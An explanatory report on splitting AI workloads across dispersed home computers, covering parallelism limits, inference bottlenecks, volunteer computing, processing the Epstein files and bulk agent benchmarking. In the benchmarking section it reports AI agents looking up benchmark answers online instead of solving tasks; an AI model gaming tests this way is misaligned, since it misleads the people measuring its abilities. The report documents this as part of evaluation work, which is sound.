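# Which AI workloads can be split across dispersed computers, and which cannot

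## What makes AI work easy or hard to spread across many computers

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its developer has released its parameters, or weights, the trained numbers that determine its output. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Anyone who downloads a model still needs the machines to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. The earlier Kimi K3 has the same number, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Yotta Labs (2026), a computing vendor. Eight data-centre graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) with 192 gigabytes of memory each would have no room to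 spare for anything but the weights, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving the model to users. A high-end gaming PC has one GPU with perhaps 24 or 32 gigabytes.

People who download such models own computers, many of which sit idle for most of the day, and some companies already pool these idle machines. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* describes two new marketplaces and an older one, Salad, which lists more than 60,000 home GPUs active on its network each day. The two new marketplaces are aiming at smaller open models rather than the largest ones. Pools like these are dispersed compute, meaning computers in many places, with many owners, connected by ordinary internet links.

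A countervailing use of AI is one that helps people check, resist or match a powerful body they are outside of, such as a government or a large company. These people rarely own a data centre, so much of what they can do with an open-weight model depends on what their scattered computers can do together.

A pool of home computers is harder to use for AI work than a data centre. The pool's memory is split into small, separate pieces. A home connection of 100 megabits a second moves 12.5 megabytes a second, while the links between GPUs in a modern AI server move more than a terabyte a second, roughly a hundred thousand times as much. Owners switch their machines off, or start a game, in the middle of a job. Whoever sends out the work may know nothing about these owners, and so has no particular reason to trust the results. How much these problems matter depends mostly on how the work can be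 divided.

### Independent tasks and serial work

Independent tasks are tasks that can each finish without the result of any other. In serial work, each step needs the result of the step before it. Here is a small job of each kind, with an arrow wherever one step needs another's result:

```
Mostly independent:

  read A (10 min) ──┐
  read B (10 min) ──┤
                    ├──> merge (5 min)
  read C (10 min) ──┤
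  read D (10 min) ──┘

Serial (9 min each):

  draft ──> test ──> fix ──> test ──> fix
```

Either job takes 45 minutes on one machine. On four machines, the reading job takes 15 minutes. The four readings run at the same time and take ten minutes, and the merge step, which combines their results into one answer, takes five. The drafting job still takes 45 minutes, with three machines idle throughout.

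Two quantities describe any graph of this sort: the total work and the longest dependent chain. The longest chain takes 15 minutes in the reading job and 45 in the drafting job. On *n* machines, a job takes at least as long as its longest chain and at least the total work divided by *n*. If no machine stands idle while a task is ready for it, the job finishes within the longest chain plus the remaining work divided by *n*. For the reading job on two machines, these bounds give a range of 22.5 to 30 minutes, and the actual time is 25. The bounds ignore the time machines spend sending each other data, so they are optimistic for computers on the internet.

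A cruder calculation needs only one number, the share of the work that can run in parallel. Amdahl (1967), an IBM computer designer arguing against machines with many processors, observed that "housekeeping" (moving and arranging data) made up about 40 percent of the instructions that computers executed, and that it seemed to be sequential. Even if a specialised machine cut that share by half or a little more, he reasoned, housekeeping alone would cap the gain at five to seven times. His paper contains no equations. What later writers call Amdahl's law puts the argument as a formula, in which *p* is the parallel share of the work, *n* the number of machines and *S* the speed-up:

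S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

The serial share, 1 − *p*, never shrinks, however large *n* becomes, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

| Parallel share of the work | 10 machines | 100 machines | 1,000 machines | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 9.9× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 91× | 100× |
| 99.9% | 9.9× | 91× | 500× | 1,000× |

A thousand machines give a 91-fold speed-up if 99 percent of the work is parallel, but less than tenfold if 90 percent is. The small share of work that cannot run in parallel largely determines the speed-up from a large pool, but matters much less for a pool of ten.

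*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories, for three physics programs whose serial share was 0.4 to 0.8 percent. Amdahl's formula would allow only about 110 to 200, because it holds the size of the problem fixed. Gustafson argued that people who get a bigger machine almost always run a bigger simulation in the same time, so the parallel part grows while the serial part stays about the same. If *n* is the number of processors and *s* is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, the scaled speed-up is *n* + (1 − *n*)*s*. With 1,000 processors and a serial share of 1 percent, the scaled speed-up is 990, compared with 91 under Amdahl's formula.

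Which figure applies depends on what the pool is for. A newspaper that must process a fixed archive by its publication date needs Amdahl's. A group that would test ten times as many programs if it had ten times as many machines can use Gustafson's. Gustafson's figure doesn't help with a job that is one long chain of dependent steps, because there is no parallel part to enlarge.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether the same limit holds for teams of AI agents, meaning models that act through tools over many steps. They gave teams of one to five agents jobs of twenty programming subtasks each and varied how many of the subtasks depended on others. The gains followed the order that Amdahl's law predicts, with the largest when eighteen of the twenty subtasks were independent, smaller ones when ten formed a chain, and almost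 none when sixteen were interdependent. Even the mostly independent jobs fell short of the theoretical bound, with a typical speed-up of 2.19 times, though the shortfall was not significant for one of the three models tested. The researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, which removed much of the need to coordinate, so a team that has to divide up its own work would probably gain less.

Splitting a job among AI agents adds work that Amdahl's formula leaves out. An agent has to explore a task before it can do useful work on it, and parallel agents must each rediscover conventions and assumptions that a single agent would learn only once. *SquidAgent* (2026) calls this re-exploration. It should add little work for a thousand unrelated letters and a lot for a thousand parts of one big program.

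### Prefill, decode and batching

The same distinction applies within a single answer. Inference, which is running a trained model to get output, has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole input at once. In decode, it writes the output one token (a unit of text, often a word or part of one) at a time. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so writing an answer is serial work that takes as many steps as the answer has tokens.

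The two phases also strain different parts of the machine. During prefill, a GPU can apply each weight it fetches from memory to thousands of input tokens, so its arithmetic units stay busy and their speed limits how fast prefill runs. During decode, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the GPU loads the weights for a single token, uses them once, then loads them again for the next. Most of the arithmetic units wait for data. In the roofline model, a chip's speed cannot exceed the smaller of two numbers: its peak arithmetic rate, and its memory bandwidth (the data it can read per second) multiplied by the number of operations it performs on each byte. Decoding a single answer involves very few operations per byte, so memory bandwidth limits its speed.

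The top speed is therefore the memory bandwidth divided by the amount of weights read per token. A graphics card that reads 1,000 gigabytes a second, running a model for which it must read 8 gigabytes of weights per token, can write at most 1,000 / 8 = 125 tokens a second. Methods that guess several tokens ahead and check them together can beat this limit by a modest factor. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does the same calculation for the A100, an older data-centre GPU. With a bandwidth of 2,039 gigabytes a second and a 14-gigabyte model, the limit is about 145 tokens a second, while the A100's arithmetic units could in principle handle roughly 10,000.

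Batching uses the idle units by processing several requests together. If 32 requests are waiting, the card can read the weights once and use them to write the next token of all 32 answers. In the example above, each pass over the weights still takes 8 milliseconds but produces 32 tokens instead of one, which raises total output from 125 to as much as 4,000 tokens a second. An answer of 1,000 tokens still takes at least 8 seconds. Lian and colleagues cite benchmarks in which a single request used 5 to 10 percent of a GPU's effective capacity and a batch of 64 used 80 to 90 percent. Those percentages differ somewhat from the ratio of 145 to 10,000, presumably because the benchmarks count capacity differently, but by either measure a card that serves one request at a time leaves most of its computing capacity unused.

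Batching has limits. Each answer in the batch needs its own key-value cache, the working memory where the model stores what it has computed about the text so far. The cache grows with the text, and the card has to read it too. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that larger batches brought diminishing gains in output while the time per token rose. A big enough batch makes arithmetic the bottleneck again, though *SPAD* (2025) notes that caches and limits on waiting time make this rare in practice.

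Latency is the time between requesting a result and getting it, while throughput is the amount of work finished per unit of time, however long each item takes. Serving systems often trade one for the other. Lian and colleagues ran a model of 32 billion parameters on a server with eight GPUs, using traffic like that of software agents, in which each request immediately follows the previous answer. With inputs of about 64,000 tokens and no limit on waiting time, the server generated 5,130 tokens a second. The strictest scheduling for a quick first word cut throughput to 2,050 tokens a second. With inputs of 8,000 tokens, the loss was only 15 percent. A bulk job, such as processing an archive overnight on a pool of computers, can use all the available throughput because nobody is waiting for individual results.

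Adding machines, like using a bigger batch, increases throughput. If a thousand cards each run their own copy of the model, they can generate a thousand answers in the time one card takes to generate one, but they can't generate a single answer any sooner. Better hardware also speeds up a single answer less than one might expect. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites estimates that chips' peak arithmetic speed has grown threefold every two years, while their memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold.

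NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs in question, ran a small demonstration with its free program PAIR. PAIR sends each whole request to whichever computer in a household is ready for it, and never divides a request between machines. In the demonstration, an AI agent split the job of sorting out a household's inbox among five helper agents. The job took 18 minutes on one laptop and 8 minutes and 48 seconds on three machines. The figures are NVIDIA's own and come from one unofficial set-up of three unequal machines on a local network, so the factor of two means little in itself. NVIDIA says that highly sequential tasks, and tasks dominated by one long call to the model, may benefit less.

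### Volunteer computing

Volunteer computing, in which members of the public let research projects use their computers for calculations, began long before there were language models. The first such project, a search for large prime numbers, started in 1996. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) describes the software that most later projects have used, which Anderson and his team developed at Berkeley. When the paper was written, about 700,000 devices were taking part in some 30 projects. Anderson estimated that a typical large project, whose volunteers paid for the machines and electricity, spent about $100,000 a year on computing power that would have cost $42 million to rent from Amazon.

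A program on the volunteer's computer asks the project's server for a job, downloads the input, runs the job at the lowest priority and uploads the result. The project sets a deadline for each job, and if the result hasn't arrived by then, the server gives the job to another machine. Volunteers' devices differ in speed by several orders of magnitude, so a job that takes five minutes on one could take a week on another. Projects can create jobs of different sizes to suit different devices. *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013), a paper from a project that looks for spinning stars, describes BOINC's basic principle as treating everything except the central servers as unreliable and possibly malicious.

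According to Anderson, volunteer computing works for large groups of jobs where the rate of completion matters. It works less well where each job must finish quickly, needs extreme amounts of memory, or moves a lot of data relative to the computing it does. His account predates the spread of large language models, but little in it depends on the kind of program the volunteers run.

### The six conditions

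Putting the limits of inference together with the experience of volunteer computing gives six tests for whether an AI workload suits dispersed compute.

1. No task waits for another. The work consists of many independent tasks, and the longest dependent chain, including any merge step, is short compared with the total.

2. The model and its working memory fit on one machine. Some large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token: Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card gives 104 billion out of 2.8 trillion. As Featherless AI, a company that hosts models, points out, this saves computing and does not save memory, because the next token may need any part of the model. A pool of home computers will therefore mostly run much smaller models, and the test is really whether a smaller model does the task well enough.

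3. Little data moves per unit of computing. A page of text is a few kilobytes, which a home connection sends in under a millisecond, and a model may spend seconds on it. The weights are a bigger load. At 100 megabits a second, 8 gigabytes take about 11 minutes to download and the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 would take a day and a half. But a machine needs to fetch them only once. BOINC has a feature for this situation, which keeps a large file on the volunteer's computer and sends that computer more jobs that use it.

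4. Someone else can redo a late or lost result. This requires that the job start again from its input without harm, and that the deadline leave time for a second try. Anderson suggests deadlines of a few weeks for work where only throughput matters. He warns that a short deadline can backfire, since it rules out many of the machines that might have done the job.

5. Checking and merging a stranger's result costs little. BOINC's usual check is to run each job on two unrelated computers and accept the result if they agree, which at least halves the capacity of the pool. Its refinement is to check a machine less often once it has a record of correct results, and this brings the cost down to little more than one run per job. Language models make the comparison harder. They normally choose their words partly at random, so two honest machines can return different text, and agreement is a useful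 test only if the answer is short or the software removes the randomness. Merging varies just as much. A computer can add up 10,000 yes-or-no answers in an instant, while 10,000 essays are a new reading job.

6. Strangers may see the input. Encryption protects a document on its way to a volunteer, but an ordinary home computer has to decrypt it before the model can read it, and the owner can then read it as well. Published records pass easily. Medical files and a company's private source code do not.

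Few real tasks clearly pass or fail all six, and the result can depend on who is in the pool. Friends or colleagues who pool their own machines have less need to check each other's work and may be free to share documents that they could never send to strangers. PAIR goes further and limits the pool to a single household, accepting only machines that the user has approved and keeping prompts on the local network. Such groups are limited in size because few people know many others with good graphics cards.

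A workload that fails one of the conditions can often still be spread across many computers with more money or time. Running every job twice guards against most dishonest volunteers, and a model too large for one machine can be divided between several, although slow links then become a serious problem. Dependence between tasks is harder to overcome. If each step really needs the result of the one before, extra computers sit idle, and only a faster machine or a different method can finish the work sooner.

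## Reading millions of documents: the Epstein files

On 30 January 2026 the US Department of Justice published about three million pages of records on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who died in jail in 2019 while facing federal sex-trafficking charges. A law that President Trump had signed the previous November required the release. Epstein had known politicians, executives, academics and a prince, and many people wanted to learn what the records showed about them and about the government's handling of the case. Searching the files is therefore a clear example of a countervailing use. Reading them looks like a good job for dispersed compute, since each page can be read independently, but putting the pages together afterwards is harder.

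### The size of the release

The Department of Justice said that it had published over 3 million pages that day, and nearly 3.5 million counting earlier releases. Some accounts mistook pages for documents. For example, the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, reported over 3.5 million documents, more than twice the real number.

*Where Are the 3.5 Million Epstein Pages?*, an audit by the keeper of a volunteer archive, counts about 1.4 million files in the release, averaging about two pages each. Every page in the main series has its own serial number, and the last is 2,858,498, so the series has at most that many pages. CBS News found about 2.7 million pages still public after the Department had taken down more than 47,000 files. According to the audit, the Department called the CBS analysis "fundamentally flawed" but has never explained how it arrived at 3.5 million. For estimating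 computing time, 3 million pages in 1.4 million files is close enough.

### What newsrooms and volunteers built

The Department's website has a search function, but editors at several newsrooms told the Reuters Institute that it was hard to use. The BBC copied the documents into its own database and built a search system for them. The Guardian used Giant, an in-house tool, and the Miami Herald loaded the files into Google's Pinpoint and a legal platform called Everlaw.

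The New York Times went furthest with AI. Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2026), in *Epstein Files Engine*, describe an agent that takes a reporter's question in plain English and writes database queries to answer it. The queries run over the released files, the newspaper's own archive and a feed of other outlets' headlines, so the agent can report what the files contain about a person and which parts are new. A prototype took its first question two days after the release. By mid-June more than 100 journalists had asked 4,500 questions, and at least 20 of the resulting reports had contributed to published articles. These figures show that reporters found the Engine useful, but Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how often its answers were right.

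Volunteers built tools for the public. The best known is Jmail, which displays Epstein's emails as if the reader had logged in to his inbox. According to CJR's *You've Got Jmail* (2026), two programmers, Luke Igel and Riley Walz, made the first version in five hours in November 2025, for an earlier, smaller batch of files. By mid-February the site had drawn more than 25 million visitors since the January release. Igel had put in about $10,000, donations paid for the rest, and more than ten volunteers helped to run it. Other volunteers made searchable archives of the whole release, including epstein.academy's *Epstein DOJ Document Archive v2*, which offers the text of 1.42 million documents with 10.6 million extracted names and other items.

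These volunteers contributed their time more than their computers. Jmail extracted the text from the PDFs with help from a company, Reducto, according to a report in The Verge quoted in beSpacific's *AI-Powered Epstein Files Research Databases and Data Explorers*. Another group paid for cloud services that took about 8 seconds a page, or roughly 80 hours for 35,000 images, according to its undated page *Digitization Process*. At that rate, processing 3 million pages one at a time would take nine months.

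One of the most consequential finds came from a BBC listener who, as far as has been reported, used no special tools. She searched the files for initials, shortened names and places, and found an email in which Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, the former Prince Andrew, appeared to share confidential documents with Epstein while serving as a British trade envoy. She told the BBC, which reported the story. Police arrested Mountbatten-Windsor later in February on suspicion of misconduct in public office. Reporters at The Times, by contrast, used the Engine to find leads and then checked the original documents. One of their stories was about Goldman Sachs's top lawyer, who left the bank after her ties to Epstein became public.

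### Which stages run page by page

Processing a collection like this involves several stages, and only the early ones consist of independent tasks:

```
file 1 ──> recognise text ──> tag and summarise ──┐
file 2 ──> recognise text ──> tag and summarise ──┤
file 3 ──> recognise text ──> tag and summarise ──┼──> remove duplicates
  ...                                             │    match names
file n ──> recognise text ──> tag and summarise ──┘    link facts
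```

Text recognition turns the picture of a page into text that a computer can search. A language model then tags and summarises the text, recording, for example, who wrote it, when, and whether it mentions a payment. The Times has a program for such work called Cheatsheet, which resembles a spreadsheet, with each row an independent task. *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, from the Online Journalism Awards, describes how reporters load their material and apply ready-made AI tasks, such as summarising or classifying, which fill in structured rows and columns.

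It is natural to send each computer whole files, because the second page of a letter makes little sense without the first. This works only if the files are intact. 404 Media's *Data Hoarder Uses AI to Create Searchable Database of Epstein Files* describes an earlier archive whose maker started with thousands of single scanned pages in mixed order and had to rebuild the documents from them. Rebuilding documents requires comparing pages with each other, so it belongs with the later stages.

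### How long text recognition takes

*PaddleOCR-VL-1.5* (2026) reports the speed of a small open-weight model for reading documents on several graphics cards, including two made for gaming PCs. The model has 0.9 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 1.8 gigabytes at two bytes each. On an RTX 4090D, a high-end card, it read 1.47 pages a second. On an RTX 3060, a much cheaper and older one, it read 0.54. The whole job then takes:

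| Speed | 3 million pages on one machine | On 200 machines, each available half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 pages a second (RTX 3060) | 65 days | 15.6 hours |
| 1 page a second | 35 days | 8.3 hours |
| 1.47 pages a second (RTX 4090D) | 24 days | 5.7 hours |

The last column assumes that the work divides evenly and that no machine waits for pages. If a scanned page takes up 200 kilobytes, each of the 200 machines needs 3 gigabytes, which would take four minutes to download on a 100-megabit home connection. The computer that hands out the pages must send 600 gigabytes in all. That would take 13 hours on the same kind of connection, longer than the reading itself on the faster cards, so the organiser would need a proper server or several people to share the sending.

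Data-centre chips have a surprisingly small advantage here. With the same software, an H800, a data-centre GPU, read 1.78 pages a second, only about a fifth more than the RTX 4090D. Different software raised the H800's speed to 2.43 pages a second. Laptops can do this work too. *PP-OCRv6* (2026) presents a family of far smaller models, the smallest of which took 0.96 seconds per image on an Apple M4, a chip in ordinary Macs. The test images were a mix of documents and general scenes, so the model's speed on the Epstein files might differ.

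These speeds may be too high for old or faded papers. The PaddleOCR test used pages at only 72 dots per inch. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a project that extracted the text of millions of German academic PDFs, used 300 dots per inch, which gives about 17 times as many pixels per page. The work could also go faster than these speeds suggest, because the PaddleOCR test used software with little tuning for each card, and some of the Epstein PDFs already contain usable text.

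Small models also suit this task better than large ones. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) found that two large commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, took 10.73 and 37.51 seconds a page on business documents. A customer can send a commercial service many pages at once, so these times limit a large job less than they would on the customer's own machine. But they suggest that the model-size condition, a serious obstacle for many uses of dispersed compute, is a minor one in text recognition.

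A single rented GPU could also do this job. The newest of these models, described in the *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), read 10.21 pages a second on one B200, a recent NVIDIA data-centre GPU. It would take about three and a half days to read 3 million pages at that speed. Two hundred gaming PCs with RTX 4090D cards, each available half the time, would match about 14 B200s, though the two speeds come from different models tested on different pages. For a collection of this size, a pool saves a few days or a modest rental bill. A pool would be more useful for a collection a hundred times larger, or for people who can't rent.

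The time for tagging and summarising is harder to estimate because it depends on how much the model writes. At 4,000 tokens a second, the speed in the earlier batching example, one card would take about 21 hours to write a 100-token summary of every page, plus the time to read the pages. This is again a small job for a pool.

### The merge step

Duplicates are the first problem that no machine can solve using only its own pages. Exact copies are the easiest to find. Before the main work starts, a program computes a short fingerprint of each file and keeps one file per fingerprint. *RefinedGAW* cut 84.9 million PDFs to 15.0 million this way, avoiding almost 70 million text-recognition jobs. A second pass compared the extracted text and removed another 2.4 million.

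The same trick would have saved almost nothing on the Epstein files. According to the page-count audit, a volunteer project found only 40 exact copies among the about 531,000 PDFs in the largest part of the release. The same letter may appear many times, but each copy has a different serial number and may be a new scan, so the files are not identical.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore built a method called Diff that looks for pages which are nearly the same. It turns each page into a list of 449 numbers. Of these, 384 represent the meaning of the text and 64 represent the pattern of light and dark in the image, while the last is a constant that prevents errors on blank pages. For two pages with both text and image, the similarity score is

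s = (text similarity + image similarity + 1) / 3

where each similarity is at most 1. Diff counts the pages as duplicates if *s* is at least 0.92, which means that the two similarities must add up to at least 1.76.

Volunteers' machines could compute such lists with an open model while they had the pages in memory, and send back only the numbers. At four bytes a number, the lists for all 2.68 million PDF pages in the Times's inventory take up less than 5 gigabytes. Comparing every page with every other takes about 3.6 trillion comparisons, or roughly 3.2 quadrillion arithmetic operations. A graphics card that performs 30 trillion operations a second would need about two minutes at full speed. Real software would be slower, and the Times used a ready-made search service instead. Still, one machine can do this part of the merge step, and it adds little to the longest dependent chain.

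Accuracy is a harder problem than computing time. The Times tested Diff afterwards on a sample of 400 pairs, which one person labelled. Only 28 percent of the pairs Diff flagged were true duplicates, and Diff caught 86 percent of the true duplicates in the test. A stricter threshold of 0.97 raised the first figure to 64 percent but cut the second to 26 percent. Diff flagged about 630,000 pages, so some 450,000 were probably not duplicates. An example query in the paper leaves out every flagged page, so a reporter who relied on it could miss pages that appear nowhere else.

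Matching names is similarly difficult, because a machine that extracts names from one email can't match the initials in it to a full name in another file. The lists of names are small enough for one computer to hold, but deciding which entries refer to the same person requires evidence from many documents. Linking facts, such as a payment in a bank record and a meeting in a calendar, depends on those decisions, so any mistakes in them carry over to the links.

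People then have to check the results. The Root's *What NYT Journalists Are Finding in The Epstein Files*, relaying the Times's own account, says about 24 journalists had reviewed about 3 percent of the material after two weeks. At that pace, the whole collection would take more than a year. AI can help them choose which pages to read first, but the Times still required its reporters to check every finding against the original document. A pool that cut text recognition from days to hours would not shorten that checking.

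### Splitting a question: the Minions experiment

A large language model can also do the merge step. *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a large model can combine the work of a small one, with the aim of reducing cloud costs. The small open-weight model ran on the user's own computer, where the documents were, and GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, ran in the cloud.

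In the first version, the two models exchanged messages. The small model read the whole document, and the large one sent it questions until it could answer the user. This was very cheap because the large model never had to read the document, but it was less accurate. The small model did badly on instructions with several parts. In one test, giving it the parts as separate requests improved its performance by 56 points. It also did worse on long texts. Its performance on a simple extraction task fell by 13 percent as the text grew from under 1,000 tokens to over 65,000.

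The second version, Minions, avoids both difficulties by cutting up the work:

1. The large model sees the user's question, but not the document, and writes a short program. The program cuts the document into chunks and pairs each chunk with a simple instruction, such as to find the total revenue for 2015. A program of under fifteen lines can create hundreds of these jobs.
2. The small model runs the jobs in parallel. For each one it either returns an answer with an explanation and a citation, or abstains because the chunk has nothing relevant. The program throws the abstentions away.
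3. The large model reads the remaining answers. It then either gives a final answer or writes new jobs for another round.

The researchers used questions about company reports (FinanceBench), patients' medical records (LongHealth) and scientific papers (QASPER). The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the average cloud cost per question, with the user's own computer counted as free. "8B" and "3B" are Llama models with 8 and 3 billion parameters.

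| Method | Average | FinanceBench | LongHealth | QASPER | Cloud cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads everything | 72.4 | 82.6 | 74.8 | 59.8 | $0.233 |
| 8B model alone | 44.4 | 32.6 | 46.8 | 53.8 | none |
| Plain chat, 8B | 63.0 | 80.4 | 63.5 | 45.0 | $0.008 |
| Minions, 8B | 70.9 | 80.4 | 74.0 | 58.2 | $0.042 |
| Plain chat, 3B | 51.8 | 69.8 | 48.2 | 37.2 | $0.010 |
| Minions, 3B | 66.2 | 72.6 | 70.3 | 55.8 | $0.052 |

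With the 8B model, Minions kept 97.9 percent of GPT-4o's accuracy at less than a fifth of the cost. Plain chat kept 87 percent at about a thirtieth of the cost. The advantage of splitting depended on the task. On the financial reports, the 8B model was equally accurate with or without splitting, but splitting cost over seven times as much. On the medical records, splitting raised accuracy by more than ten points.

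Cutting the chunks from 100 pages to 5 raised accuracy by 11.7 points, but the large model had to read 2.4 times as many tokens to merge the results. Raising the number of instructions per round from 1 to 16 raised accuracy by up to 14 points and doubled the tokens the large model read, while going beyond 16 reduced accuracy. Asking the small model the same thing repeatedly also stopped helping after about 16 attempts, because the large model had trouble finding the right answer among the noisy responses. So even when the small jobs cost nothing, running too many makes the final answer worse.

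Narayan and colleagues ran the small jobs on one device, but a pool could share them because the jobs within a round are independent. However, each question requires a new pass through the text. That is fine for a 100-page report but wasteful for 3 million pages, because every question would occupy the pool for hours.

As in Minions, the large model in the newer Epstein Files Engine writes code instead of reading the collection, then merges what comes back. The engine avoids the repeated reading because its code searches text, captions and fingerprints that the Times prepared in advance, so an answer takes minutes. In the Minions paper's tests on financial reports, GPT-4o did better with at least 50 chunks found by keyword search than with the entire document. But search did worse than Minions at summarizing whole novels, where the relevant material is spread throughout. A pool could be most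 useful for preparing the collection once, with a large model then answering questions from the result.

### What page-by-page reading misses

Some facts can be found only by comparing documents. In February NPR's *Justice Department withheld and removed some Epstein files related to Trump* reported that 53 pages of FBI interviews and notes seemed to be missing from the public database. They concerned a woman who had accused President Trump of abusing her when she was a minor, an accusation the White House rejects. An FBI record showed that agents had interviewed her four times, but the database held only one interview. NPR found the gap by comparing three sets of serial numbers with FBI logs and a list of documents prosecutors had given to the lawyers of Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell. The independent journalist Roger Sollenberger had reported the discrepancy first. According to the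 page-count audit, the Department posted some of the missing interviews in early March.

A model that read each of these pages separately would have found nothing wrong. A merge step could find such a gap, but only if the first pass had recorded all the serial numbers, including the older ones stamped on the same pages, and someone had thought to compare them. If the first pass keeps only a summary of each page, the pool has to read everything again to recover the numbers.

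The Times told the Reuters Institute that AI was especially prone to mistakes around redactions, the black bars that hide names and other details. If an email's sender is redacted, a model asked who sent it may guess a plausible name, and a summary that repeats the guess will look like any other. Sometimes the hidden name is visible elsewhere in the files, because the Department released the same page twice with different redactions. Nguyen and colleagues consider these pairs the most useful near-duplicates and the easiest to miss. A machine that has only one of the copies cannot tell that the other exists.

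A machine that processes only a single page also cannot easily recognise a forgery, because spotting one often means comparing it with other records. The Department warned that the release might include fake documents, since it contains everything relevant that the public had sent to the FBI.

When every machine follows the same instructions, a fault in them can cause the same error in all the results. *DOJ Document Removal Audit* (2026), a volunteer project, checked the links to nearly all of the 1.4 million files and at first reported that 78,234 were gone. A second scan cut the number to 67,784, and a further correction brought it to about 64,000. The first count was too high because the Department's age check had returned a "not found" message to the volunteers' program for thousands of files that were still there. Running the same test on more computers would have been faster but would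 not have fixed the error.

### Papers that strangers may not see

The public release of the Epstein files does not fully settle whether strangers may see the input. CBS News reported that the release exposed personal information or photos of nearly 100 survivors, and that one document had unredacted photos of 21 of them. Charley Maher of Bellingcat, an investigative outlet whose online community was studying the files, told the Reuters Institute that many contained child sexual abuse material. The Department later took some files down, but it could not remove them from other people's computers. A pool that started work on the first day would have put such pages on volunteers' machines without their knowledge, and possessing some of those images is a crime in many countries.

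Leaked papers are riskier still, because details in an unpublished leak can reveal who leaked it. Jmail also works with a separate set of about 20,900 emails and attachments leaked from Epstein's Yahoo account, of which about 13,000 were public at the time of the page-count audit. Lawyers' correspondence with their clients is normally privileged, meaning that a court can't demand it, but a lawyer who passes it to strangers may lose that protection.

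Removing names before sending the pages out does not reliably protect the people named in them. *LeakageBench* (2026) tested automatic redaction on images of documents and found that a high share of them still leaked personal information, even when the test was more lenient about where the tool had to place its redaction boxes. One miss is enough to expose someone. If a tool catches 98 percent of names and a page has ten of them, the chance that it misses at least one is about 18 percent, assuming that the misses are independent.

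A newsroom can run text recognition on its own computers instead of strangers'. Twenty computers with cards like the RTX 4090D, working half the time, would read 3 million pages in about two and a half days. Tagging can also stay in the building. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work by Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert, which showed how newsrooms with few resources could search documents with small models on their own machines. Merging is harder to keep private, because the model that combines the answers handles the most sensitive findings together. In Minions, that model ran in the cloud and received extracts from the documents, and the researchers set aside the question of privacy. A newsroom with secret papers would have to merge the answers with a model small enough to run on its own computers, or find a data centre it trusts.

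## Testing models in bulk: the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and Stockfish's volunteers

AI companies publish test scores for their own models, and outsiders who want to check those scores have to run tests themselves. Most tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way to score each answer, such as exam questions with an answer key or software bugs with a program that checks the repair. A benchmark is easier to split than the Epstein files because its tasks are independent and scored separately, and the results are merged by averaging the scores. A machine that finishes a task only has to send back the task's number and whether the model passed.

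### 21,730 agent runs

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes HAL, a project that tests AI agents in this way. HAL made 21,730 runs, each a single attempt by an agent at a task, using nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or a little under two dollars each, and used about 2.5 billion tokens, an average of 115,000 per run.

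Running a single benchmark one task at a time could take weeks. HAL cut this to hours by renting hundreds of virtual machines, which are simulated computers in a data centre, and using them all at once. For each task, its software does the following:

1. It starts a fresh virtual machine, or a container (a lighter way to seal a program off from the rest of a computer), and copies in the files the task needs.
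2. It runs the agent, records every call to the model, and enforces the task's time limit if there is one.
3. It copies the results back, deletes the machine and compares the agent's answer with the correct one.

If each run took ten minutes, 21,730 runs would take five months on one machine and about 12 hours on 300 machines. HAL's agents never share a task, so adding machines doesn't create the coordination problems that agents have when they work together.

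Princeton University's *HAL* website now shows a total of 26,597 runs. The team has paused adding new models and is instead studying reliability, including whether an agent behaves consistently. Testing consistency means running the same task several times, which creates even more independent work. The team has also declared the CORE-Bench benchmark solved. It tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, scored 77.8 percent with automatic grading and 95.5 percent after people corrected the grading. Running the same automatic grading on more machines would have repeated its errors, as with the miscount of missing Epstein files.

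An average can also hide how agents got their answers. Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-5 to search the logs of several benchmarks for suspicious behaviour, and found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks. They also found that the official agent program for a customer-service benchmark included real test questions among its worked examples. They had to discard the results of those runs, which had cost about $1,000.

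### How many tasks a test needs

Kapoor and colleagues ran most of their tests only once, without margins of error, because repeating them would have cost too much. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate such margins. He treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

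SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the margin of error at 95 percent confidence, *m*, is 1.96 times as large. Solving for *n* gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

The margin of error is widest at a pass rate of 50 percent, where reducing it to 2 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0004, or about 2,400 tasks. Halving the margin requires four times as many.

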